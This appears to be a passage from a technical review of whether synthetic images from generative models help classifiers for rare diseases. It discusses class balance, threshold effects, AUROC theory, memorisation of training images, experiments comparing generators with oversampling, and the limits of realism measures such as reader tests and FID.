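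Autor and colleagues attribute this to heavy weights flattening the scores. With 99-to-1 weights, an image with a 10% probability of disease should score 0.92 and one with a 50% probability 0.99, so the network gains little by learning to tell the two apart. Giving the rare class more influence did not help the network learn, but the experiment does not show how much the ranking itself suffered, because their weighted loss depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that rebalancing did not improve ranking in clinical prediction from patient records, where it lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 on average.

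Deep networks may also stop responding to class weights as training goes on. Once a network has memorised its training images, the differences between labels and scores that drive training are so small that they stay close to zero even when multiplied by 49. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that a weighted loss made no difference to deep networks trained on an imbalanced set of everyday pictures. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) traces the benefit of weighting to the early stages of training. The small neural network may have been the exception in Musayev's results because its training stopped early.

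### Separating class weight from generator error

Adding generated images changes the class balance, as class weights do, but the distribution of those images is not quite that of real patients. Ma and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing what training would aim for, given unlimited data, on three mixtures of images. The first is the original mixture, with 2% diseased. The second is balanced, and all of its diseased images come from real patients. The third is also balanced, but most of its diseased images come from a generator. Any difference between the first two is due to class weight alone. Any difference between the last two is due to generator error, which they measure as the average distance that generated cases would have to move for their distribution to match the real one.

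The effect of class weight then depends on whether the model is *well specified*, which usually means that it can represent the true pattern in the data. Here, the best version of the model for any class balance only needs to rank patients by the likelihood ratio, and the exact scores don't matter. A *misspecified* model cannot do this, for instance because it can only draw a flat boundary where the true one is curved.

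### When the model can already rank correctly

For a well-specified model, the original and the balanced data lead to the same ranking if there is enough of either. With limited data, generated images could still help by reducing the effect of chance, and Ma and colleagues derive limits on how far AUROC can fall short of the best possible value. Leaving out some constants and logarithms, the limits are:

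original data: K / √n

with generated images: K / √(n + m) + M × (m / (n + m)) × generator error

Here n is the number of real training images, healthy and diseased, and m is the number of generated images. K grows with the number of adjustable weights in the model, and M reflects how sensitive the model is to a shift in its training images. Adding generated images shrinks the first term and introduces the second.

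With 10,000 real images and 9,600 generated ones, the first term falls by 29%, while the generator error is multiplied by 0.49. The total falls only if M times the generator error is less than about 58% of the original limit. With 2,250 generated images, the first term falls by 10%, the factor is 0.18, and the break-even point is 53%. These are upper limits, not predictions, so the calculation only illustrates the trade-off. For F1 at its best threshold, both terms are also divided by the prevalence, which multiplies them by 50 for a disease that affects 2% of patients.

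As the dataset grows, the comparison increasingly favors the original data over the generator. Quadrupling the number of real images halves the limit for the original data, which is a square-root rate. The generator learns only from the diseased images, and without assumptions about their distribution, its error falls very slowly when each case has many features. With ten features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many diseased cases. Ma and colleagues also prove that no training method can improve on the square-root rate in general, either for AUROC or for balanced accuracy at the best threshold.

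K is large, however, when a large network is trained on few images. Reducing the effect of chance may then help more than the generator's errors hurt. Generated images could therefore improve the ranking of a well-specified model, although Ma and colleagues' theory does not establish how often this happens.

They tested the well-specified case on artificial data with ten features per case, 10,000 training cases, a 5% minority class and 100 repetitions. They fitted three kinds of model, each matched to how the data were generated, and used SMOTE or repeated copies of minority cases to close anywhere from none to all of the gap in class size. For two of the models, the results were indistinguishable from training on the original data on all four measures (AUROC, AUPRC, and balanced accuracy and F1 at tuned thresholds). The third model estimates the distribution of each class and computes the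 likelihood ratio directly. Copies did not change its results, but SMOTE worsened all four measures, and more so as the share of SMOTE points increased, because points on the lines between minority cases do not follow the true distribution.

### When balancing improves the ranking itself

Training a misspecified model on the original data and on balanced data can produce different rankings. At a = 2%, the ideal score is hard for a limited model to reproduce because it rises only from 0 to 0.155 as t goes from 0 to 0.9, then climbs to 1 as t covers the last tenth. At a = 50%, the ideal score is t, a straight line. Ma and colleagues prove that the straight line is easier to approximate for a model whose output cannot change faster than a certain rate, and for a small neural network with a cap on the size of its weights.

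Unlike most image classifiers, neither of these models ends in a sigmoid. With a sigmoid, moving from 2% to 50% adds 3.9 to every logit, and the bias term in the last layer can supply that. The sudden climb is therefore probably a smaller obstacle for most image classifiers than for the models in the proofs.

When 2% of the training images show the disease, learning to recognise it can lower a classifier's loss only slightly. A network that gives every image a score of 0.02 already has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.098. On balanced data, the best constant score is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693, so learning to recognise the disease can lower the loss about seven times as much. A model with limited capacity trained on the original data may therefore reach a low loss by fitting the healthy images closely and largely ignoring what distinguishes the sick ones.

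Ma and colleagues prove that under severe enough imbalance this puts a ceiling on the original model's AUROC, and they derive a guaranteed minimum gain from balancing. That minimum is the gap between the ceiling and the best possible AUROC, minus the error that remains on balanced data because the model is limited, the error due to the finite sample, and the generator error. If these errors add up to more than the gap, no gain is guaranteed, though balancing may still help. They also note that it is hard to check in practice whether the original model has the kind of ranking error that balancing corrects, since that would require knowing the true likelihood ratio.

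Their remaining simulations have the same size and minority share as before. Besides SMOTE and repeated copies, they include new minority cases drawn from the true distribution, a benchmark that no real study could have.

Ma and colleagues first fitted logistic regression to four kinds of data. In three of them, a weighted sum of the inputs can rank the cases almost perfectly, and AUROC and AUPRC stayed nearly the same whatever cases they added, even about 9,000 new genuine ones, enough to balance the classes. In the fourth, where the minority is a mixture of two different groups, adding cases raised AUROC and lowered AUPRC. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, adding cases often greatly raised balanced accuracy and F1. Tuning the threshold of the model trained without added cases gave results comparable to the best of these, as expected from the argument.

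New genuine cases, by contrast, substantially raised the small neural network's AUROC and AUPRC, and the gains lasted up to full balance. Copies and SMOTE also helped, but their gains peaked at moderate amounts, and most of their AUPRC gain had disappeared by full balance. Even with thresholds tuned for every version, training with added cases generally gave better balanced accuracy and F1 than the original data, so the improvement did not come only from a moved threshold. Dushenev and colleagues found a similar pattern with generated chest X-rays. Moderate numbers raised F1 and larger numbers brought diminishing returns, although F1 alone cannot show whether the ranking improved.

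The copies contain no information that the original minority cases lack, so their gain must come from the change of balance. The further gain from genuine new cases shows how much the new information helped. For a rare disease, then, an improved AUROC after adding generated images does not by itself show that the classifier learned anything from those images, because oversampling the 200 real ones might have done the same.

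The network may also not have needed balancing. In one of the two datasets, a weighted sum ranks the cases as well as possible, and logistic regression learned this ranking from the original data. A network with two hidden layers can represent the same ranking. Ma and colleagues attribute their network's failure to learn it to training under severe imbalance, which made the network behave like a limited model. They stopped training when results on held-out data no longer improved. If that rule was based on accuracy, training could have ended before the network learned to rank, because calling every case healthy already scores 95%. A different stopping rule might have recovered some of the gain without adding any cases. Musayev's network had the same two layer sizes, 64 and 32, and also stopped early, so the two results are less independent than they seem.

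### How many cases to add, and when to add none

In a companion paper, *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, Ma and Zhang (2026) ask how many generated cases to add. They judge a classifier by its balanced loss, which gives the sick and healthy groups equal weight however rare the disease is. This loss penalises the low scores of a classifier trained on imbalanced data even if its ranking is perfect, so an improvement may partly come from a shift in the scores rather than a better ranking.

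Even so, they identify a situation in which adding generated cases cannot be expected to help. If the healthy and diseased cases already pull the model's weights equally strongly at the best solution for balanced data, changing their proportions has almost no effect there, and the new cases contribute only generator error. This occurs, for example, when the two classes are mirror images around a midpoint and the model is a weighted sum trained with squared error.

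Ma and Zhang simulated adding synthetic cases to a dataset of 100 minority and 2,000 majority cases. The balanced loss generally got worse as they added more cases from SMOTE, or from a generator that had the true spread but a centre estimated from the 100 real minority cases. Only cases drawn from the true distribution improved the loss.

In other situations, the best number of generated images can be far more than full balance requires. In one example, the centre of the diseased cases lies one unit from that of the healthy cases, but the generator places it only half a unit away, as if it drew the disease too mildly. Full balancing then leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Adding four times as many generated cases makes the error vanish as the data grow, because the extra weight on the disease compensates for its mild appearance. With 9,800 healthy and 200 diseased images, that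 would mean 38,400 generated images instead of 9,600. This works only because the generator errs along the line between the healthy and diseased cases. If it errs in another direction, for example by adding a texture that neither group has, changing the number of generated images cannot correct the error.

Since nobody knows in advance which situation applies, Ma and Zhang recommend trying several numbers of generated samples and keeping whichever gives the lowest balanced loss on real validation data. In their simulation with mirror-image classes, this led to adding few or no generated samples in the vast majority of runs. For a rare disease, the validation set must again contain enough real diseased cases to tell the options apart.

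### Generated cases depend on the real ones

The limits on AUROC assume that every generated case is independent of the real ones. A generator trained on the same 200 diseased images as the classifier violates this assumption, because any peculiarity of those 200 patients affects both. Ma and colleagues note that training the generator on one part of the data and the classifier on the other would restore independence. With 200 images, that would leave about 100 for each, a large loss of training data to satisfy the theory.

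Results for SMOTE suggest that the assumption matters. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the difference between the average loss on SMOTE's cases and the true average loss on the minority class, taking into account that SMOTE makes its cases from the real ones. Part of this limit shrinks as SMOTE produces more cases, but other parts depend only on the number of real minority cases. In Ma and colleagues' formula, the whole first term keeps shrinking with every added case, so the formula is probably too optimistic about large numbers of images from a generator trained on a few patients.

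Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, propose a correction for the bias that comes from treating generated cases as real. In the example, they would train the same type of generator on 200 of the healthy images, generate more healthy images with it, and compare the classifier's loss on those with its loss on the remaining 9,600 real healthy images. The difference estimates the generator's bias, and they would add it to the loss on the generated diseased cases. The correction relies on the generator distorting both classes in the same way. If the generator drew normal lungs well but a rare lesion badly, as it might with X-rays, the correction would probably be too small. They found the correction most useful where the generator's distortion was considerable.

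All of the simulations use small sets of numerical features, not images from a GAN or a diffusion model, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a single measure of distance does not capture how these generators behave. A diffusion model trained on millions of other images could be more useful than SMOTE because it adds outside information. It can also make mistakes that SMOTE cannot, such as drawing a lesion with the wrong texture. The simulations are good evidence that balancing can change a neural network's ranking, but not good evidence of how large the effect is for medical images.

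### What a study has to report

To show that generated images had more than the effect of moving the decision threshold, a study needs to report a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, on real test patients. Higher recall, balanced accuracy or F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is not enough, because these can rise without any improvement in ranking. For results that depend on a threshold, the researchers need to choose it separately for each classifier, using real validation patients whose images were not used to train the classifier or the generator.

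They also need the right classifiers to compare. The following comparisons, all on the same test patients, separate the effects:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Original classifier at 0.5, against the same classifier at a tuned threshold | The effect of the threshold |
| Original classifier, against one trained with oversampling, both tuned | The effect of balance on the ranking |
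| Classifier trained with oversampling, against one trained with generated images at the same effective minority share, both tuned | What the generated images add |

Oversampling may encourage memorisation, so reweighting is a useful second reference in the last two comparisons. The gain may rise and then fall as the number of generated images grows, so the researchers should test several numbers, including zero, and choose among them using the validation patients. They should also repeat the training runs, since a small difference between two single runs could be chance.

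The most direct test for a clinic is to compare recall at the same false-positive rate. Suppose the original classifier flags 50% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, while the classifier trained with generated images flags 80% and 6%. The original classifier's threshold can be lowered until it also flags 6% of healthy patients. If it then flags 80% of sick patients, the generated images had the same effect at that threshold as lowering it. If it flags only 70%, the new classifier ranks patients better in the range the clinic uses, and in a test set with 200 sick patients it finds 20 more of them with no more false alarms. The comparison with oversampling is still needed to show whether those 20 are due to the generated images or to balancing the classes.

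## What a generated image can add beyond the real cases

Oversampling balances the classes by repeating real cases, without a generator. Generated images are therefore worth adding only if they give the classifier information that the repeated cases don't. That depends on the generator's training data, and its images of the disease often come from the same few patients as the classifier's.

### New images and new patients

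Suppose a hospital has 20 chest X-rays of tuberculosis, all from patients with cavities near the top of the lungs. Tuberculosis can also spread through the blood and fill both lungs with tiny spots. A generator that learned the disease only from these X-rays can vary the size of the cavities and the shape of the body, but it has no examples of the spots to learn from. Adding 9,600 of its images to the training data would not help a classifier recognize tuberculosis in a patient with spots.

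Small collections often miss a subtype. If a subtype accounts for 5% of cases, a random sample of 20 patients has no examples of it 36% of the time. Even a sample of 200 patients has no examples of a subtype that accounts for 1% of cases 13% of the time.

Samples generated from the same training cases give no independent information about the wider population, as *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) points out. The number of real cases in the smallest combination of patient group and diagnosis limits the generator. If 10 of the 200 diseased patients are children, the generator learns what the disease looks like in children from those 10 cases.

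A generator can also neglect a subtype that the real cases do include. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, work out how this changes an ideal classifier's scores. With 200 real and 9,600 generated images of the disease, a patient's logit rises by

log(1 + 48 × g / f)

where g is how often the generator draws the patient's appearance and f is how often real patients with the disease have it. If the generator is accurate, g equals f and every logit rises by 3.9, the constant that balancing adds. If it draws an appearance half as often as it should, the rise is 3.2, and if it never draws it, there is no rise at all. Patients with the neglected subtype then drop in the ranking, possibly below healthy patients whose logits rose by the full 3.9.

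Hassanat and colleagues conclude that any part of the rise beyond the constant part is distortion. They define *information gain* as the improvement over the best of three simple alternatives: adding no cases, weighting the classes and tuning the threshold. Across 91 methods of generating minority cases for tabular data, the median gain in F1 was below 0.01.

This is a good argument against SMOTE and similar methods, but it concerns the scores that training would approach with unlimited data. A network trained on a few hundred images falls well short of those scores. Those oversampling methods also used only the dataset itself, unlike an image generator pretrained on millions of pictures.

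### Where more information can come from

Ma and Zhang give limits on how accurate a generator can become. If it learns only from the minority class, its error shrinks at best in proportion to one over the square root of the number of minority cases. If the classes share structure that the generator can use, the limit depends on the total number of cases instead. With 200 diseased images out of 10,000, the second limit on error is about one-seventh of the first.

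Researchers can test whether a source of extra information helps by changing only the generator's training data and keeping the real cases, the classifier and the number of generated images the same. They should also try giving the extra information to the classifier directly, for example by pretraining it on the same scans, since a generator may be a roundabout way of using them.

The most common source of information beyond the real cases is pretraining on other images. A generator learns about light, texture and the shapes of bodies from millions of photographs. Its training images may also include common diseases, but probably few examples of a truly rare one. *SECONDGRAM*, which predicts measurements from follow-up MRI scans, tests the effect of pretraining by comparing a diffusion model trained only on the scarce follow-up data with one first trained on a much larger set of MRI measurements.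 For images, another test is to generate some before adapting the generator to the disease. If these help the classifier as much as images generated after adaptation, the 200 real cases contributed little to the generator.

A generator trained on all 10,000 images can place a lesion among the ribs and hearts of thousands of healthy patients, which makes the classifier less likely to mistake a peculiarity of the 200 diseased patients for a sign of disease. However, *Decision Boundary-aware Generation for Long-tailed Learning* (2026), which does not deal with medical images, found that using the common class to generate rare examples mixed the features of the classes and shifted the rare class away from its true distribution. On an X-ray, this might mean lesions that fade into healthy tissue. Comparing a generator trained on the diseased images alone with one trained on both classes would test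 whether the healthy images help.

Unlabelled scans can contain new patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 2%, 100,000 unlabelled scans include about 2,000 diseased ones, ten times as many as the 200 labelled cases. The generator can learn what those scans look like, but it still has to rely on the labelled cases to connect an appearance with the disease. Training the generator with and without the unlabelled scans would show what they add. Pretraining the classifier on them is an especially important control.

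A larger group of patients at another centre is the surest source of information beyond the local cases, because it includes more confirmed cases of the disease. Privacy rules keep most medical images inside the hospital that made them, as *LCMem* (2025) explains, so a centre may prefer to share generated images. Researchers can compare a generator trained at the other centre with one trained locally by testing both on local patients. They should also test a classifier trained at the other centre, which might do just as well without any images being shared.

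Finally, every generator has built-in assumptions about how images vary. SMOTE treats points between two minority cases as minority cases too. A neural network tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. Such assumptions can be right about nodule size, since an intermediate size is plausible, but wrong about subtypes, since few patients may have something halfway between cavities and spots. Comparing two types of generator trained on the same images can test the effect of these assumptions, because any difference between them must come from how they work.

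### Near-copies of the training images

A generator may also return its training images almost unchanged. The reason lies in how a diffusion model removes noise. Given a noisy image, the best estimate of the original is a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on those closest to it. Suppose the squared distance from the noisy image is 9 to training image A and 10 to training image B. A's weight relative to B's is

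e^((10 − 9) / (2σ²))

where σ is the size of the noise. At σ = 1, A counts about 1.6 times as much as B, so the estimate blends the two. At σ = 0.2, A counts about 270,000 times as much, and the estimate is simply A. The noise is tiny in the last steps of generation, so a network that had learned its task perfectly would always end at a training image. Real networks learn it imperfectly, which is what lets them produce anything new.

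*Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) checks for copies by comparing each of 38,000 generated CT slices with two sets of 200,000 real ones, using two measures of similarity. The first is the correlation between pixel values, which reliably detected simulated copies that kept the original layout. The second compares features from a network trained to recognise copies, and it also detected copies whose geometry had changed.

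Published copying rates do not all measure the same thing. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), on brain MRI, reports the share of training images with at least one duplicate among a much larger number of generated images. Other work reports the share of generated images that are copies. If 7,000 of 10,000 generated images copy the same 20 of 200 training images, the first rate is 10% and the second is 70%. The first rate can also rise when researchers generate more images from the same generator.

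The cut-off for counting a generated image as a copy also matters. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a method for adapting medical image generators, found no generated image with a structural similarity above 0.95 to any training image, even on its smallest dataset of 454 images, but such a strict cut-off finds only near-identical pictures. Its second test was more informative. It compared the generated images' distance from the training images with their distance from real images that the generator had never seen. The two distances were about the same, whereas images from a generator that memorises would be much closer to the training images.

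Hassanat and colleagues also recommend comparing generated cases with real cases that the generator has not seen. A SMOTE case lies between two real minority cases, and the nearest case in the training data is usually one of those two, so it nearly always passes a check against that data. On a diabetes dataset, 30 of the 91 methods passed this check, but none passed when the team generated cases from half of the data and checked them against the other half. Their standard is harsh, because it also rejects many real minority cases that look like majority ones, but withholding data is sensible for images too.

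Pixel comparisons and copy detectors may miss a generated image that shows a training patient in a new picture. *LCMem* counts a generated image as memorised if it shows the same person as a training image, even in a different picture. A new picture of the same person may teach the classifier to ignore posture or exposure, but it does not add a patient to the data.

Medical image generators often copy their training data. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites a large evaluation by Dar and colleagues in which the models had memorised more than 37% of patient records and nearly 70% of generated samples were copies of patient data. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) reports that Akbar and colleagues found diffusion models more likely than StyleGAN, a type of GAN, to memorise brain MRI scans and chest X-rays, particularly when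 the dataset was small. Dar and colleagues also found that other types of generator copied data, but their lower image quality made the copies harder to recognise, so a low copying rate may partly reflect poor images.

A generated image that copies a real one adds little for the classifier, since a generator that only copies does about the same as oversampling. Such a copy can also breach the patient's privacy. A generated image that isn't a copy may still be useless, because what is new in it may be wrong.

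### An experiment with cats and dogs

*An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation*, published in November 2026, gives an unusually clear measurement of how much generated images add, though it uses small everyday photographs and is not a medical study. The training set had 100 cat photographs and 1,000 dog photographs. The researchers increased the number of cat images to 1,000 in several ways, trained the same type of classifier from scratch each time, and tested it on other real photographs. Accuracy on cats corresponds to recall, and accuracy on dogs to specificity.

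| Cats in the training set | Cats correct | Dogs correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 11.8% | 96.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 real, repeated to make 1,000 | 13.6% | 97.1% | 55.4% |
| 100 real, 900 from a diffusion model trained on the same 100 | 26.2% | 93.3% | 59.8% |
| 100 real, 900 from a second type of generator trained on the same 100 | 38.8% | 91.9% | 65.3% |
| 100 real, 900 from a diffusion model trained on the whole collection | 77.5% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
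| 1,000 real | 79.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

Repeating the real cat images barely helped, so class imbalance was not the main problem. Compared with repetition, adding 900 real cat images raised cat accuracy by 66 percentage points, while adding 900 diffusion images raised it by 13, about a fifth as much. Part of the gain from diffusion images may come from a shift towards predicting "cat", since dog accuracy fell by four points and the study reports no AUROC. But balanced accuracy also rose, and the gains were similar with three other random selections of 100 cat images.

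The second type of generator was trained on the same 100 photographs and did better, so the difference comes from its built-in assumptions. Its network does not take the noise level as an input, which should make it blur the distinctions between individual training images. The near-copy test flagged 47.1% of the diffusion model's cats but only 23.6% of the second generator's. The test compares a generated image's distances to its two nearest training images, so in medical data it could miss a copy if the training set held two very similar scans of one patient.

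Images from the diffusion model trained on the whole collection nearly matched real cat images, but that model was trained on far more cats than the classifier was. The equivalent for a rare disease would be a generator trained on thousands of other patients with that disease. The result shows that a generator can pass on information from a large collection, but it doesn't show that pretraining on unrelated images can replace missing patients.

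### When generated images make the classifier worse

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, tested very small classes with another non-medical collection, photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. They cut three breeds to 20 training photographs each and five to 50 each, and left about 155 for each of the others. Then they added 500 generated images to each of the eight reduced breeds. The classifier had already been pretrained on a large set of ordinary pictures, and they repeated its training three times.

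| Images added to the rare breeds | Accuracy on rare breeds |
|---|---|
| None | 81.0% |
| Altered copies of the real photographs | 79.1% |
| FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets | 77.8% |
| Stable Diffusion adapted with LoRA | 82.7% |
| Half FastGAN, half Stable Diffusion | 80.7% |

The drop with FastGAN was statistically significant, but the gain with Stable Diffusion was not. FastGAN harmed the breeds with 20 photographs most. In one run, accuracy for one of these breeds, the Birman cat, fell from 47.5% to 30%. FastGAN's images of these breeds formed two or three tight clusters away from the real photographs in the classifier's feature space. This is mode collapse, and it does more harm than copying because the classifier learns a narrow and inaccurate representation of the breed.

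I would not put the whole drop down to the GAN, however.

Altered copies of the real photographs also lowered accuracy, by 1.9 points compared with 3.2 for FastGAN images. Part of the harm may come from adding too many images. Adding 500 made each rare breed more than three times as numerous as a common one, and Gupta and Brown did not try smaller numbers. They suggest that GAN images become harmful somewhere between 20 and 50 real images per class, but they tested only those two sizes and call the boundary a hypothesis.

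*Disentangling dataset size from synthetic diversity in tuberculosis chest X-ray classification* (Pink and Sykes, 2026) compared generated X-rays with duplicates of real ones. The generated X-rays came from a GAN and from a diffusion model already trained on chest X-rays. Each classifier received 4,000 training updates, and each set of generated images had a control with the same number of duplicated real X-rays. The duplicates gave the best results, and large proportions of generated images made the classifier worse, most sharply with the GAN. The classifier trained with duplicates reached an AUPRC of 0.998, which left little room for improvement. The study is good evidence that generated images can fail to beat oversampling, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for a disease that is harder to classify and has fewer patients.

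### How many generated images per real one

In 2023, Sagers and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish nine skin diseases, using the same number of real photographs of each. With 16 or 32 real photographs per disease, adding ten generated images for each real one raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. Every disease received the same number of generated images, so class balance cannot explain the gains. Adding 25, 50 or 75 generated images per real one brought no significant further gain. With 228 real photographs per disease, adding ten generated images per real one changed accuracy by −2.2 to +2.0 points, depending on the method, and none of these changes was significant.

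In one comparison, training on 32 real and 320 generated photographs per disease gave 29.4% accuracy, and training on 64 real photographs per disease gave 26.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 320 generated photographs therefore improved accuracy about as much as 32 more real ones. Some of that improvement may come from longer training, because adding the generated photographs makes the set eleven times as large, so each pass makes eleven times as many updates. Pink and Sykes ruled this out by fixing the number of updates.

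Dushenev and colleagues varied the ratio of generated to real images for a rare finding in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays. They had about 50 real X-rays with the finding, so a ratio of 4 means about 200 generated images.

| Generated per real image | Recall | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | 0.193 | 0.846 |
| 0.5 | 0.412 | 0.459 | 0.767 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.407 | 0.848 |
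| 2 | 0.370 | 0.430 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| 10 | 0.570 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| 20 | 0.540 | 0.537 | 0.741 |

F1 is highest at a ratio of 4, where recall is nearly six times as high as without generated images. But AUPRC is lowest at that ratio, and no ratio improves it noticeably. The generated X-rays seem to have raised the scores of diseased patients without improving the ranking, and they seem mostly to have made it worse. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might have worked better.

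Dushenev and colleagues had already given errors on the rare class more weight, so the starting recall of 13% is surprisingly low. The network had probably memorised its 50 positive X-rays, which makes class weights ineffective. The same method did improve the ranking on photographs of industrial tiles, where AUPRC for detecting cracks rose from 0.141 to 0.313 at a ratio of 4. The results vary erratically from one ratio to the next, and the study gives no error ranges, so the exact ratio at which they peak means little.

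Ma and Zhang's theory explains why no single ratio can be right. In their example of a generator that draws the disease too mildly, the best number of generated cases is the number needed for full balance divided by

3a − a² − 1

where a is the distance from the healthy cases at which the generator places the centre of the disease. The true distance is 1. With 9,800 healthy and 200 diseased images, an accurate generator should produce 9,600 images. One that draws the disease slightly too mildly (a = 0.9) should produce about 10,800, and one that exaggerates it (a = 1.2) only about 8,300. Nobody can measure a without knowing the true distribution, which is why they choose the number by validation.

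One study tested how many synthetic cases to add when predicting death, sepsis and septic shock from the records of about 50,000 hospital admissions. These records are tables of measurements, not images, and the added cases came from SMOTE and similar methods. The best number was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than the number needed to balance the classes, depending on both the outcome and the method. Choosing the number by five-fold cross-validation on the balanced loss did about as well as the best number in every case.

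But the smallest of their minority classes had 2,585 patients. With 50 diseased X-rays, each fifth would contain only ten. Ma and Zhang suggest repeating the whole procedure with different random divisions when the results are noisy. This makes the choice more stable, but every division still uses the same 50 patients.

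## Realistic images and useful images

Testing generated images properly requires training a classifier on them and testing it on enough real patients with the disease, which is slow and uses up scarce cases. Many researchers instead judge the images by how real they look. Generated images are *realistic* if expert readers cannot tell them from real ones, or if the two sets are similar in a statistical comparison. They are *useful* if adding them to the training set makes the classifier better on real patients.

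An image can be realistic without being useful. Suppose a developer asks a generator for chest X-rays of a collapsed lung, whose main sign is a thin line where the lung has pulled away from the chest wall. If the generator draws a realistic chest without the line, a radiologist may well take it for a real X-ray, but it is still labeled as a collapsed lung, so it teaches the classifier to call a normal chest diseased. A blurred X-ray with strange ribs and the line in the right place would not pass for a real one, yet it might help the classifier.

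### Reader tests

In a reader test, doctors look at a mixture of real and generated images and say which is which. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 generated by two general-purpose image models. The radiologists recognised 45% of the generated X-rays and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for generated. They recognised only 34% of those made by adding disease to a healthy person's X-ray. When they saw the generated X-rays they had missed, each next to a real X-ray of the same disease, they picked out the generated one 82% of the time.

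Other reader tests have given very different results. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists judged 48.7% and 52.0% of MRI scans of pituitary tumours correctly, no better than guessing. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, two dermatologists judged 71% and 62% of melanoma images correctly. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, doctors spotted nearly all the images from one type of GAN but mistook more than three quarters of those from diffusion models for real or augmented photographs.

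None of these results shows that the images contain the right disease. Wang and colleagues told their readers which finding each X-ray was supposed to show, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether the models had generated it correctly. *Synthetic Generation and Latent Projection Denoising of Rim Lesions in Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) has a better design. A radiologist reviewed 110 image slices in two experiments, first sorting them into real and generated, then testing the labels by sorting them into lesions with and without the characteristic rim.

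### Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common statistical measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A network called Inception-v3, trained on everyday photographs, converts each image into 2,048 features. FID then compares the features of the real images (r) with those of the generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μ is the list of average features and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The symbol tr means the sum of the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

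(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

A lower FID means the sets of real and generated images are more similar. If a feature of the real images has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, generated images with an average of 4 and the same standard deviation get an FID of 1, and so do generated images with the correct average but half the standard deviation. The second set lacks unusual cases, which could matter much more for a rare disease than the slight shift in the first set.

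FID also ignores labels when researchers calculate it for all classes together. Swapping the labels of the generated mild and severe cases would ruin the training set but leave the FID unchanged. Calculating it separately for a rare disease is unreliable, because estimating the covariance matrix properly takes roughly 2,048 real images and 2,048 generated ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, the best generated X-rays had an FID of 53 for all 320 images, but between 85 and 100 for single diseases with 80 images each, probably in large part because the samples were smaller. The FID between two random halves of the real X-rays, with 160 images each, was 43.

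### Do better scores mean better classifiers?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on photographs of the retina in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*. Their training set had 2,616 images with glaucoma serious enough for referral and 78,537 without. They trained a GAN on the glaucoma images and saved ten versions of it, from an early one that produced crude images to a late one that produced realistic images. With each version they generated 75,921 glaucoma images, enough to balance the classes, and measured the average F1 of two classifiers on real photographs.

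FID improved from 176 to 17 over the ten versions, but in 38 of the 45 pairs of versions, the one with the worse FID led to the better F1. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between worse FID and better F1 was 0.69. With seven versions of a diffusion model, the one with the better FID led to the better F1 in 13 of 21 pairs, which could easily be chance. Six other distance measures, including one based on a network trained on retinal images, did not do significantly better.

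Wu and colleagues are unsure of the reason but suggest a loss of variety, too few difficult cases and images that do not match their labels. The threshold may also have contributed. A classifier can easily learn to treat crude images as a separate group, which would leave its scores for real patients almost unchanged. Realistic images would raise those scores, and at a fixed threshold this can lower F1 by adding false positives, since only 3% of the test patients had glaucoma. The comparison uses F1 rather than AUROC, so it cannot show whether the ranking also got worse.

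FID did better in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh generated 275,472 images of seven types of skin lesion, using 16 combinations of training time and guidance strength. They used each of 16 quality measures to select 8,012 images in the real class proportions, and trained a classifier on the selected images alone. The average F2 over the seven classes, which is like F1 but gives recall more weight, was 0.475 with randomly chosen images, 0.511 with images chosen by FID and 0.542 with real images. Of the 12 measures that score images one by one, 11 did worse than random choice, though each was run only once and many of the gaps are small enough to be chance.

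Selecting by FID raised F2 from 0.548 to 0.680 for vascular lesions, which had 114 real training images, but gave no measurable benefit for dermatofibroma, the rarest class, with 92. The validation set contained only 23 dermatofibromas, so that estimate is rough. The combination selected by FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs, which increases the risk of near-copies.

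On a separate test set, adding generated images to the real ones raised F2 from 0.515 to 0.556 with random images, 0.570 with FID and about 0.585 with a method that weights the measures differently for each class. Adding random generated images therefore accounted for most of the gain. The weighted method's advantage over FID did not hold for a second type of classifier.

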